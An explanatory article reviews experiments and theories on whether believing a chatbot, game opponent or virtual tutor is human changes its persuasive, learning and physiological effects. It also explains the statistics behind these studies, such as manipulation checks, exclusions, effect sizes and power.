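# Does believing that a machine is human change how much it influences people?

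## The question and how an experiment can isolate belief

People often respond to computer programs that converse with them, teach them or play games against them much as they respond to other people. Researchers in communication and psychology have studied this tendency since the 1990s. Some of them study whether people respond differently to the same words, face or game moves if they believe another human produced them. The answer matters for the design of teaching software, virtual characters and chatbots. It also matters for law, because Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers since August 2026 to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

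To isolate the effect of belief, a researcher can show two people the same argument against a conspiracy theory, telling one that it comes from an expert and the other that it comes from an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran an experiment close to this with 955 participants. Each participant described a conspiracy theory or other belief that they held and experts reject, rated their confidence in it, exchanged two rounds of messages with a language model (a program that generates text), and rated their confidence again. Confidence fell, with no significant difference between participants who were told the source was an AI and those who were told it was an expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design for theories about Covid-19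 and found a larger fall when the source was labelled human. To compare these results, we need to know what participants actually believed about the source, which is harder to establish than it may seem.

### Control, label and belief

*Actual control* is whether a human or a computer produces the partner's behaviour. *Stated identity* is what the researcher tells the participant about the partner, directly or through a label on the screen. *Perceived agency* is whether the participant believes the partner is controlled by a human or by a computer.

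Much of the older research concerns digital characters. In this research, an *avatar* is a character that a human controls, and an *agent* is one that a computer controls (not, as in recent usage, an AI that carries out tasks). Researchers also use both words for what participants merely believe about who is in control. For example, *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) defines the terms by who is really in control, but the people in its "avatar" group faced the same computer-controlled character as everyone else and only believed that a human controlled it.

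*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) covers all four combinations of actual control and perceived agency. Participants answered questions from a virtual interviewer on a screen. For some, a hidden operator chose the interviewer's responses, and for others, software did. Independently of this, the researchers told each participant either that the interviewer was automated or that a person was controlling it.

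| | Participant believes a human is in control | Participant believes a computer is in control |
|---|---|---|
| **A human is in control** | An operator runs the character, and the participant knows it | An operator runs the character, and the participant takes it for software |
| **A computer is in control** | Software runs the character, and the participant thinks an operator does | Software runs the character, and the participant knows it |

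Moving along a row changes the belief but not the source of the behaviour, while moving down a column changes the source but not the belief. The most obvious comparison, between a person and a chatbot that are both honest about what they are, runs diagonally from the top left to the bottom right, so it changes both the belief and the source.

The diagonal comparison cannot isolate belief because people and language models write differently. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that readers describe language models' messages as logical and based on evidence, and human messages as richer in vivid imagery and personal stories. Suppose that a chatbot's better evidence adds 5 points of persuasion and that its readers' distrust of machines takes 5 points away. A researcher who compared the chatbot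 with a human writer would see no difference, and might wrongly conclude that belief has no effect. Both the actual source and the believed source may well matter. *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Nowak and Fox, 2018) reports a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which persuasion was greater both when a human was in control and when people believed that one was.

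A *label-only experiment* isolates belief by producing the partner's behaviour in the same way for everyone and changing only the partner's stated identity. Gallegos and colleagues did this with fixed text. They had 1,601 Americans read a policy message written by a language model and labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The partner can also be human. In Asterhan and Babichenko's *The social dimension of learning through argumentation*, an accomplice of the researchers followed a script in online discussions with learners, some of whom believed they were arguing with a computer.

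In a live conversation, two participants do not read identical words, because a language model's replies depend on what each participant types. Boissin and colleagues found that people who thought they were writing to an AI used a narrower vocabulary. Any systematic difference between the groups still begins with the label, however. Researchers have to prevent the partner from finding out which label the participant has seen. Gratch and colleagues did not tell their operators the label and discarded 21 sessions in which an operator had learned it anyway.

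Changing what people are told about a speaker may not change what they believe, even in a carefully controlled experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot, with or without a prominent notice that it was an AI. Afterwards, 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group, including those who had seen no notice, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. The notice hardly changed belief, so the experiment measures how a label affects people who already know they are talking to an AI.

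### Producing the belief

The most elaborate method lets participants meet the supposed partner. In *The Mere Belief of Social Interaction Improves Learning* (Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz, 2007), a Stanford University study, each participant met "Alyssa", a confederate posing as another volunteer, and played a board game with her for five minutes. The participant then put on a virtual reality headset and read questions aloud to a character across a table. Half of the participants were told that Alyssa was controlling the character and called it by her name, while the others were told that it was a computer and called it "Computer". The character gave everyone the same recorded answers.

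Other researchers explain to participants who or what they are talking to. Gratch and colleagues used diagrams and a short speech, in which the interviewer either "uses artificial intelligence to have a conversation with you" or "is like a puppet" for a colleague in another room. A written label takes even less effort, but it can be vague. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, the label "expert" only implied that the expert was human.

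People who have used chatbots may not believe that a fluent, instant reply comes from a human just because they are told so. Ballot and colleagues therefore tried to make the claim more believable. They presented the supposed partner as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a matching backstory. The system paused before replying and made occasional spelling mistakes, and the study was open only during office hours. To keep the wording comparable, a second run of the model rewrote the replies in a human-like tone under both the human and machine labels.

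Such props have drawbacks. The researchers delayed the summary of the participant's belief only under the human label, so the two groups differed slightly in timing as well as in what they had heard. The rewritten replies were also blunter than a chatbot's usual prose, which Ballot and colleagues acknowledge may have clashed with what people expected of an AI.

### When the belief fails

Most researchers include a *manipulation check*, a question that tests whether participants believed what they were told about their partner. The answers often show that some did not. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6 per cent of people who saw the AI label believed it, against 89.3 per cent of those who saw the human label. Boissin and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an "expert". Of these, 45 per cent later wrote about the partner in terms that clearly implied a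 human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to classify. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants suspected that supposedly human comments came from an AI because the writing was too polished, while others inferred a human author from typing errors or emotional language in supposedly AI-written comments.

Excluding participants who doubt the human label can make the label appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that the label makes no difference, and that each group of 100 people contains 30 suspicious people who do not change their minds and 70 trusting people who shift by 10 points. Both groups shift by 7 points on average. If the researchers remove the suspicious people from the human-label group because they did not believe the label, that group's average rises to 10. The AI label is true, so the suspicious people in that group are not excluded.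 Its average remains 7, and the human label appears to add 3 points.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people for doubting that their partner was human, all of them necessarily from the human-label group. The excluded and retained participants had similar ages, education and initial confidence in the conspiracy theory. They differed in gender, but the effect of the label remained after the researchers adjusted for this. None of these characteristics measures how easily a person changes their mind, and the researchers concede that they may have kept the most gullible people. In a secondary analysis, Gallegos and colleagues removed 29 people from the AI-label group and 74 from the human-label group. The estimated disadvantage of the AI label grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points on a 100-point scale. This increase is consistent with the invented example, but a real effect of belief would also produce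 it.

Exclusions can also be large. Between failed manipulation checks and spoiled sessions, Gratch and colleagues went from 239 participants to 154.

Participants may also drop out before researchers ask what they believed. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5 per cent of the "expert" group dropped out, compared with 42.7 per cent of the AI group. The researchers reran their analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, and still found no significant effect of the label.

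The safer practice is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. This measures the effect of the label rather than the belief, and it will understate the effect of belief when many people are unconvinced. For example, if believing the partner is human adds 10 points but only 80 per cent of the group accepts the story, the group as a whole gains 8. Dividing people by what they say they believed does not solve this problem, because they answer after the conversation, which may have shaped their answer.

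### What counts as influence

Researchers have measured several kinds of influence. Attitude change is a shift in a person's opinion or confidence, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange. Compliance means doing what the partner asks or advises. Researchers usually measure learning with a test afterwards; Okita and colleagues used 15 questions about how the body produces a fever, six of which had not come up in the virtual session. Cooperation means making choices that benefit the partner but leave the person somewhat worse off, such as sharing money in an economic game. Self-disclosure means revealing personal information, which matters in medical interviews because patients tend to hold back what embarrasses them.

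How participants rate a partner is separate from how much it influences them. A participant may find a character likeable or competent, or report strong *social presence*, the feeling of being with another social being, and still ignore everything it says. Gallegos and colleagues note earlier evidence that people's ratings of political messages do not reliably track how much those messages persuade. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) pooled 20 studies of virtual reality and found that believing a human controlled the character raised social presence and improved evaluations of the character, but they found no effect on behaviour.

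Okita and colleagues measured bodily arousal through skin conductance, which rises as the skin becomes moister. Arousal may help explain why someone learns more from a partner they believe is human, but it is also distinct from influence, because a person can be alert and remain unconvinced.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, criticise an earlier meta-analysis for combining perceptions, emotions, task performance and physiological measures into a single quantity called social influence. In their own review, they sorted responses into 23 types and analysed each separately.

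### Effect sizes and missing effects

Studies that use different scales need a common unit. The *standardised difference*, written *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose that people who believe their partner is human change their opinion by 12 points on average, and people who believe it is a computer change theirs by 10. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 2/20, or 0.1, and the two groups overlap almost completely. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the same difference gives a *d* of 0.5. A variant called *g* corrects for a bias in small samples. Zhou and colleagues treat a *g* of 0.1 as negligible, 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

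A *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty of an estimate as the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. Gallegos and colleagues estimated a difference of −1.04 points (AI label minus human label), with a 95 per cent interval from −2.89 to 0.80. Because the interval includes zero, they found no significant effect. But the interval also allows that the AI label could reduce persuasion by almost 3 points, which is more than a quarter of the 9.74 points by which their messages moved opinion on average.

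To show that an effect is small, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They decide in advance the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In the usual version, an effect passes if its whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside those limits. Gallegos and colleagues set no such limits. Their interval happens to fit within 3 points either side of zero, but it extends to −3.74 when doubters are excluded. This illustrates why researchers should settle both the limits and the choice of participants beforehand.

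Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did set such limits, at 3.7 points in either direction, equal to a *d* of 0.15. They estimated the effect of the AI notice at 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval fell within the limits, so the effect passed the equivalence test. The limits were fairly wide, since 3.7 points is almost a third of the 12.6 points by which the chatbot moved people who saw no notice. The interval also includes a reduction of about 2 points, which could matter to some readers.

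## Theories of why the belief should or should not matter

Some psychologists would have expected the notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment to make almost no difference, because they think people respond automatically to conversation, whatever produces it. Others expect a partner to have more influence when people believe it is human. A few expect it to have more influence when people believe it is a machine, because a machine seems neutral and cannot look down on anyone. These psychologists disagree about whether, and at what point, belief affects how a person responds to a partner's behaviour.

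### Social rules applied automatically

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people treat computers and television much as they treat real people and places. They reasoned that, for almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people evolved to respond to social behaviour without first checking its source. A computer that uses language, reacts to its user or fills a role such as tutor gives some of the same cues as a person. In their account, these cues trigger a social rule that the user knows from dealing with people, and the user follows it regardless of what they believe about the computer.

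Reeves and Nass used politeness as their standard example. A friend will probably judge an author's book more kindly when the author asks than when a stranger does. Similarly, they found that people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Later researchers have not always reproduced the result.

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) called social behaviour towards computers mindless, meaning that people apply a familiar social script without noticing that the situation has changed. Nass and his colleagues named this tendency *ethopoeia*, and their research programme became known as "computers are social actors". They distinguished ethopoeia from anthropomorphism, the sincere belief that an object has human characteristics, because their participants consistently denied having that belief.

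These experiments show that people who know they are using a computer still follow social rules, but not that they follow them as closely as they would with a person. The politeness experiment compared one computer with another, so participants might have been even more polite to a human. Nass and Moon acknowledged that direct comparisons were lacking. According to von der Pütten and colleagues, Nass and Moon reported that the first experiments to vary the partner's identity had, with few exceptions, found no stronger social responses in the "human" conditions.

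Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether users who are polite to a computer are really being polite to the person who wrote its software. They gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, as did the groups in a second study that replaced the programmer with a supposed person on the network. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself. But their result also counts against the strictest version of the media equation, in which cues alone determine the response, because telling people that a human was behind identical behaviour changed how they responded.

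Reeves and Nass allowed that people can resist automatic responses by reminding themselves, for example, that a frightening film is only a film. But this takes effort, makes the plot hard to follow and tends to lapse when they are tired or distracted. Automatic responses therefore prevail "absent a significant warning that we've been fooled". An AI label might be such a warning, but participants in the early experiments already knew they were using computers, so knowledge alone cannot be enough to prevent automatic responses. If the theory is right, any effect of a label should fade as the conversation takes up people's attention.

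Nass and Moon suspected that people would respond socially more readily to computers with more human characteristics. Von der Pütten and colleagues, who tested the rival theories in a 2010 experiment, call this the revised version of ethopoeia. It predicts that people will respond more strongly to a character that behaves more realistically, but that telling them a human controls it will still have no effect.

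*Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) developed the revision by ranking the cues. Lombard and Xu class a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape as primary cues, any one of which should be enough to make a device seem like a social being. Size, language, movement and a machine-sounding voice are secondary cues, whose effects depend on the details. For example, informal wording tends to draw stronger responses than formal wording. They also expect responsiveness to be enough by itself, including a chatbot's timing and how well its replies fit what the user wrote. People should therefore react more socially to a chatbot than to a static message, even if the words are equally good.

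Lombard and Xu's version of the theory allows belief to matter more. They argue that when social cues are weak, people who treat a device socially do so deliberately, as when drivers name their cars. They also say that the information people have about a technology can shape their response to it. They regard varied responses to machines as compatible with the theory, since people also treat children, strangers and friends differently. This flexibility makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute, because a weaker response to something people know is a machine no longer counts against it.

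### A threshold that belief helps to reach

The social psychologist Jim Blascovich and his colleagues gave belief a central role in their threshold model. *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* (Blascovich and Beall, 2010) describes how perceived agency and behavioural realism together determine how far a person feels that they are really interacting with someone. Once this feeling passes a threshold, the character can influence them. Realism comes mostly from movement, less from having the body parts to make a movement, and least from photographic likeness.

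Blascovich and Beall present the model as a diagram, without a formula, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that perceived agency and realism are each scored out of 10, and that a character needs a total of at least 10 to influence people. If people believe that a human controls the character, it scores 8 for agency and needs only 2 points for realism, perhaps from an occasional nod. If they believe that a computer controls it, it scores 1 for agency and needs 9 for realism, so it must move and react almost exactly as a person would.

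Suppose a researcher shows the same character to people who believe it is human and people who believe it is a computer. With 5 points of realism, it scores 13 in the first group and 6 in the second, so it influences only the first. With 9 points it influences both groups, and with 1 point it influences neither, so in either case belief makes no difference.

Automatic reactions have a much lower threshold. If a character unexpectedly throws a punch, Blascovich and Beall expect people to startle about as much whether they believe a computer or a human controls it. They report that participants in early experiments kept an appropriate distance from characters they knew were computer-controlled. In the example, the threshold for such reactions might be 2 points, which even the crudest computer-controlled character would reach, so belief would make no difference.

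A computer that people know is a computer also needs more realism to influence them when the situation matters to them. It needs little realism for a chat about the weather but a great deal for someone to fall in love with it. Learners usually have goals at stake, so Blascovich and Beall conclude that a computer-controlled tutor must behave much more realistically than a human-controlled one to have the same social effect on learning.

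For self-disclosure, the prediction is reversed. People tend to reveal more intimate information when they feel anonymous, so von der Pütten and colleagues inferred from the threshold model that people would disclose more to a character they believed was a computer, especially if it behaved unrealistically.

The model is hard to test by changing belief alone. Without an independent measure of the threshold, a researcher who finds no effect can say that the character was realistic enough to pass the threshold under both beliefs, or too crude to pass it under either. Von der Pütten and colleagues addressed this by varying realism as well. The model then predicts less social effect when people believe an unrealistic character is a computer than in any of the other three combinations of belief and realism.

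It is also unclear how to score the realism of a text chatbot, which has no body to move. If fluent, relevant replies count as realism, current language models may pass the threshold even when people know they are machines. The threshold model and the media equation would then make the same prediction, and an experiment that changes only whether a chatbot is labeled human or machine could not distinguish them.

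### Why a machine might have more influence

Ballot and colleagues expected their AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, partly because of the *machine heuristic*. Sundar and Kim (2019) define this in *Machine Heuristic* as a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. A sign that the partner is a machine brings this stereotype to mind and makes the person less wary. Sundar and Kim had 160 people make airline reservations and found them more likely to reveal their credit card information to an automated travel agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the difference appeared only among people who held the heuristic.

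The effect of belief therefore depends on what a person thinks of machines. Someone who thinks machines can't make nuanced judgements will probably trust a message less if it is labelled as coming from an AI. Opinions can also change with experience, whereas the reflexes in Reeves and Nass's theory should stay much the same. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing chatbots and negative news coverage may have made people warier of language models. They also doubt whether a heuristic that researchers first studied with news recommendation systems applies to a machine that argues back.

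Another reason concerns *face*, which in politeness theory covers a person's desire for approval and for autonomy. A correction can threaten both. The person may defend themselves by disparaging whoever corrected them, and then dismiss the message too. A man who has told his friends that a vaccine is a plot loses face if one of them proves him wrong, but he may lose less if he concedes the point to a program.

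*Reactance* is the irritation and counterarguing that arise when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to decide. Ballot and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which sources with fewer social cues provoked less reactance. They reasoned that people who believed they were talking to an AI would feel less pressure, argue back less and change their minds more.

The threshold model and the arguments from face and reactance all rest on the assumption that people respond less socially to something they know is a machine than to a person. Under the threshold model, this weaker social response makes the machine less persuasive. The arguments from face and reactance imply the opposite, and Ballot and colleagues expected the machine to be more persuasive because people would be less defensive.

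They tested their reasoning with questionnaires after the conversation, and the answers contradicted it. Participants whose partner was labeled an AI rated it as less neutral than did participants whose partner was labeled human (*d* = 0.52). They also felt a greater threat to their freedom (*d* = 0.26) and to their face (*d* = 0.24). Counterarguing did not differ significantly between the groups.

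Perceived neutrality still seemed to matter. It statistically accounted for about 3.9 points of the human label's advantage, while neither kind of threat detectably accounted for any of it. In the AI-label group, people who thought more highly of AI as a discussion partner also rated it more neutral and changed their minds more. This fits the finding that the heuristic works only for those who hold it, but being persuaded may have improved people's opinion of the AI. The invented human partners may also have seemed unusually neutral because of their supposed occupations.

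### Purpose and argument

People may care more about a partner's aims than about whether it is human. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people learn who tries to persuade them, why, and by what tactics, an understanding they called *persuasion knowledge*. When people notice an attempt to persuade them, they use this knowledge to reinterpret the other party's behaviour and decide how to respond. They often become more sceptical, though they may accept an attempt they consider fair.

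Persuasion knowledge theory implies that disclosing a chatbot's purpose (an *intent disclosure*) will usually reduce its influence more than disclosing that it is an AI (an *identity disclosure*). Suppose that a traveller asks a chatbot about insurance. Learning that it is an AI tells her little about its purpose, but learning that it is designed to sell her the most expensive policy gives her a reason to discount its advice.

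Whether people think their partner is a human or an AI can still matter if it changes their guess about the partner's purpose. Someone who thinks software has no motives may relax on learning that the partner is an AI, while someone who thinks about the company behind it may become suspicious. Sundar similarly said in Penn State's account of the airline experiment that machines may have no ulterior motives, but the people who run them can exploit users' trust.

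A simpler possibility is that the arguments persuade people, whoever makes them. In *dual-process* theories of persuasion, people who care about an issue concentrate on the arguments, while people who care less rely more on shortcuts such as the apparent expertise of the source. Labelling the source as human or machine should then matter least to the people who care most about the issue. The conspiracy experiments seem well suited to focusing participants on the arguments, because the chatbot replied to each participant's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory.

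A careful reader may still want to know the source, because she can judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises but has to take many of the facts on trust. Ballot and colleagues cite a theory by the communication researcher Lee in which people use the source as well as the message when they are trying to judge accurately.

These theories disagree most clearly about important topics. The threshold model and Lee's theory imply that belief will matter more on these topics, while dual-process theories imply that it will matter less. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the personal importance of health helps explain why they found an effect of the label when Boissin and colleagues did not. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two teams also collected their data at different times and described the supposed human differently.

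### Predictions by outcome

The predictions below assume that the partner behaves identically and that only people's belief about whether it is human changes. "Human" means more of the outcome when people believe the partner is human, and "machine" means more when they believe it is a computer. Some entries, especially those for cooperation, apply a theory to outcomes its proponents don't discuss.

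| Theory | Automatic reactions | Persuasion and compliance | Learning | Cooperation | Self-disclosure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media equation | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Deliberate effort can briefly weaken social responses to a machine |
| Revised media equation | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | More human-like cues strengthen responses under both beliefs |
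| Threshold model | No difference | Human | Human | Human | Machine | Differences disappear when behaviour is realistic enough, and important situations demand more realism |
| Machine heuristic | Unclear | Machine | Unclear | Unclear | Machine | Applies to people who see machines as neutral or secure |
| Face threat | Unclear | Machine | Unclear | Human | Machine | People must care more about a human's opinion of them |
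| Reactance | Unclear | Machine | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | People must feel less pressure from a machine |
| Persuasion knowledge | Unclear | No difference | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Belief matters if it changes the purpose people perceive |
| Arguments do the work | Unclear | No difference | No difference | Unclear | Unclear | People must attend to the content and be able to judge it |

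## Laboratory evidence on arousal and learning

The media equation and the threshold model disagree about learning, but both predict that automatic reactions do not depend on whether people believe a human is in control. Researchers can test this by measuring bodily arousal. Skin conductance rises with arousal and can be recorded many times a second, so researchers can see when any effect of the belief occurs during an encounter, whereas they have to wait until the encounter is over to give a questionnaire.

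### Playing against a person or a program

Some researchers have looked for this effect in games, where people are used to facing both human and computer opponents. In *Computer agents versus avatars*, Lim and Reeves (2010) studied how players respond to game characters controlled by a computer or by another player. Reeves had earlier co-written *The Media Equation*, which implies that the difference should hardly matter. We can learn about arousal and experience from experiments with games, but not about persuasion.

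*Who but not where* (Cairns, Cox and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Gajadhar and colleagues in which pairs of people played WoodPong, a modern version of the tennis game Pong. Players thought their opponent was a computer, a person online or a person in the same room, but they were always playing each other. They felt more social presence when they believed their opponent was human. The belief also affected how positive, competent and challenged they felt, but not how frustrated they felt.

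A human was in control throughout, so this design comes close to changing only what participants believed. But if both members of a pair thought they were playing a computer, both may have played differently, which would also have changed the behavior each of them faced. A scripted opponent avoids this problem.

Cairns and colleagues tested whether a human opponent also makes a game more immersive, meaning that players lose track of time and their surroundings. Other researchers had suggested the opposite, since another person might remind players of the world outside the game. The first of three experiments used a version of Pong in which a real person played the part of the "computer". Players were less immersed when they thought they faced a computer than when they thought they faced a person. The second experiment used a commercial driving game, Midtown Madness 2, and players were again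 more immersed against people. In the third, which used Mario Kart, immersion was much the same whether the human opponent was online or in the room, even after the researchers accounted for whether the players were friends or strangers.

The Pong experiment is the most informative about belief, because a person was actually playing in the "computer" condition. All three experiments relied on a 31-item questionnaire, so they measured players' descriptions of the game rather than their physical reactions to it.

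In *Agents and avatars*, Fodor, Mirza-Babaei and Good (2015) took physiological measurements while 20 people played two matches of the shooting game Call of Duty: Black Ops 2. Both matches were against the computer, but the researchers told players that one of the opponents was a person. Players' arousal differed significantly between the two matches when they first met the enemy. The results became more mixed as the matches went on.

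The fading difference fits Reeves and Nass's theory that once events on the screen take up players' attention, they respond to those events whatever they believe about the source. But the players may instead have stopped believing what they had been told. Fodor and colleagues noted that some players who were told their opponent was human did not seem convinced, and a longer match gives players more evidence about the opponent. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking players about their opponent several times during a match, although asking might make them suspicious.

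A human label does not always make a partner feel more present. In *Effect of Social Actors Perceived Agency on Social Presence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Poinsot, Gorisse and colleagues (2022) gave everyone the same computer-controlled opponent in an online image recognition game but told some players that it was human. Some players could also exchange emoticons with the opponent between rounds. The researchers measured copresence, the sense of being with someone who is aware of you in return. Emoticons significantly increased copresence among players who believed they faced a computer, and those players then felt more of it than players who believed they faced a human.

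The threshold model can explain why emoticons would help a computer more than a human, since the computer starts further below the threshold, but it does not explain why the computer would overtake the human. Perhaps players expect emoticons from a person and are struck by them only when they come from a program.

Even an apparently automatic reaction can depend on what people expect a character to do. Poinsot and colleagues describe two experiments by Bailenson and colleagues on personal space in virtual reality. In one, participants kept a greater distance from an avatar than from an agent. In the other, they moved out of the way when an agent approached but expected an avatar to stop before it got too close. These reactions depended on who was supposed to be controlling the character, contrary to what both theories predict. But it is sensible to step aside for a program that may walk straight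 through you, and doing so need not mean that people respond less socially to programs.

### Learning from "Alyssa"

Arousal might also affect how much people learn. Earlier research had linked moderate arousal with better memory for facts, and there was evidence that even infants treat human and mechanical sources differently. Okita and colleagues note that infants learn to solve a puzzle box if they see a person move its parts, but not if the parts move by themselves. However, the infants see different things in the two cases. In their virtual reality experiment with "Alyssa", the confederate posing as another volunteer, Okita and colleagues gave all learners the same recorded answers and changed only who the learners thought was giving them.

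The researchers recruited 35 college students and gave each of them five minutes to study a one-page passage on how the body produces and maintains a fever. To make the students read carefully, they told them to prepare to tutor someone. The students then met Alyssa and played the board game Operation with her, so they had all finished reading before they heard whether Alyssa or a computer would answer their questions.

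In virtual reality, the students read out nine questions about fever, one at a time. The character's answers were all correct but incomplete. Three came in a confident, excited voice, three in a flat voice and three in an unsure, apologetic voice. The researchers varied the tone partly to keep the conversation lively enough for students to keep believing in Alyssa.

In the test afterwards, some questions required students to state facts from the passage, some to connect several mechanisms, and some to explain everyday observations, such as why a dry nose might mean that a dog has a fever. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points.

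Students who thought they had been talking to Alyssa averaged about 1.2 points per question, compared with 0.98 for those who thought they had been talking to a computer. Over the whole test, that is about 18 points out of 30, compared with just under 15. The gap was about the same for the nine questions from the virtual session as for the six new ones. The character's own answers averaged only 0.7 under the same marking scheme, so the students had done more than memorise them.

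Okita and colleagues compared the two groups only after the lesson, so one group might by chance have already known more about fevers. The researchers replied that better-informed students would have done better on every question, whereas the "Alyssa" group did better mainly on questions whose answers they had heard in a tone of voice that was still fairly new to them. The same reasoning would count against the idea that these students merely tried harder on the test.

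The reply is reasonable but not decisive. Answers in a new tone mostly came early in the session, so the students may have learned more from them for some other reason, such as later fatigue or a growing suspicion that Alyssa was a recording. The reply also doesn't explain why the "Alyssa" group did better on the six new questions, which nobody had heard in virtual reality.

Skin conductance data were available for 26 of the 35 students. Among those who believed Alyssa was human, arousal rose more steeply early on, while each tone of voice was still new. The difference between the groups later shrank, much as it did in the shooting game. In both groups, arousal peaked as students finished reading the question aloud, before the character replied, so the reply could not have caused the peak.

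In both groups equally, arousal was also higher on the questions that students later answered fully than on those they answered partly or wrongly. But the researchers treated the 234 answers as independent observations, although each student gave nine of them, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They acknowledged that the link is only a correlation. A student may become more alert on reading a question because they already think they know the answer.

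### How large the effect might be

Okita and colleagues report a test statistic for the difference in learning, *F*(1, 33) = 4.14, from which we can estimate the standardised difference. With two groups, the square root of *F* is the familiar *t* statistic, here 2.03. They do not state the size of each group, but an even split of 35 people would give 17 and 18:

*d* = *t* × √(1/17 + 1/18) = 2.03 × 0.338 ≈ 0.69

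This effect is between medium and large. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 1.4, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a very large one. The result was barely significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and an *F* slightly below 4.14 would not have been.

A sample this small is also likely to exaggerate a modest effect. *Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. For 80 per cent power, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately:

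*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If believing that a teacher is human improved learning by a *d* of 0.3, which would still be useful in a classroom, researchers would need about 175 people per group to detect it reliably, or 350 altogether. That is ten times as many as Okita and colleagues had.

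An experiment with 35 people would detect a true effect of 0.3 only about one time in seven. When it did, it would overestimate the effect, because only an estimate of about 0.69 or more is significant in a sample of this size. A significant result from a small experiment is therefore some evidence that an effect exists, but a poor estimate of its size.

In a second account of the work, *Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments*, Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz explain that the character's face and voice came from the confederate whom the "Alyssa" group had met, whereas the "computer" group had met a different confederate. The students who believed they were interacting with Alyssa were therefore also hearing a more familiar voice, which might have helped them learn.

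The researchers removed this difference in a second experiment with 37 people, in which both groups met the same confederate. The advantage of believing in Alyssa grew, with *F*(1, 35) = 22.6. If the groups were nearly equal in size, *d* was about 1.6, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.3. Taken literally, the average student in the "Alyssa" group did better than about 94 per cent of the "computer" group.

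The second experiment makes it much less likely that the first result was a fluke or came only from a familiar voice. Its estimate is hard to believe, though, because it implies that a few words about who was answering had twice the already sizeable effect found in the first experiment. The two intervals overlap, so the results are compatible with a single effect of intermediate size. The same team ran both experiments with the same lesson, so any peculiarity of the fever passage or the recorded answers would have affected both.

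The supposed human was also someone the students had just met and played a game with. Some of the benefit may have come from talking to an acquaintance. If so, just labeling a tutor as human would probably help less.

### Believing and speaking

Arousal had peaked while students were reading the questions aloud, so Okita and colleagues suspected that merely believing that the listener was human was not enough to explain the learning gains. They hypothesized that students learned more because they thought they were doing something social by asking a person a question, and that this prepared them to learn from the answer.

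The researchers tested the idea by having 19 more people read the questions silently. These participants also believed that Alyssa was there reading the same questions, and they pressed a button to tell her when to answer. If students benefit from thinking about what is in Alyssa's mind as she replies, reading silently should work as well as reading aloud. If they benefit from addressing her, the silent group should do no better than students who thought they were talking to a computer.

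The result fell between the two predictions. Silent readers learned facts well but did not develop the connected understanding needed to explain everyday observations such as the dog's dry nose. Their arousal stayed flat, and they looked at the character about four-fifths as much as the other groups did. Okita and colleagues concluded that believing they are dealing with a human helps people learn facts, but that deeper understanding also requires a socially relevant action. They compared this to a lecture, where the audience knows the speaker is a person but has little chance to respond.

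This conclusion rests on weaker evidence than the basic effect of belief. The researchers compared the silent readers with participants from the earlier experiments and did not assign people to all three groups at once. Their account gives no statistical test of the difference in learning. It also lacks a fourth group, of people who read silently to what they believed was a computer:

| | Reads the question aloud | Reads the question silently |
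|---|---|---|
| **Believes Alyssa is answering** | Tested | Tested |
| **Believes a computer is answering** | Tested | Not tested |

Without this group, we cannot tell whether reading silently removes a specifically social benefit or makes learning harder for everyone. Saying a question aloud may help a person remember it, whoever is listening, and may also raise arousal because speaking takes some effort. If silent reading reduced deeper understanding just as much among people who believed they were dealing with a computer, the social explanation would be wrong.

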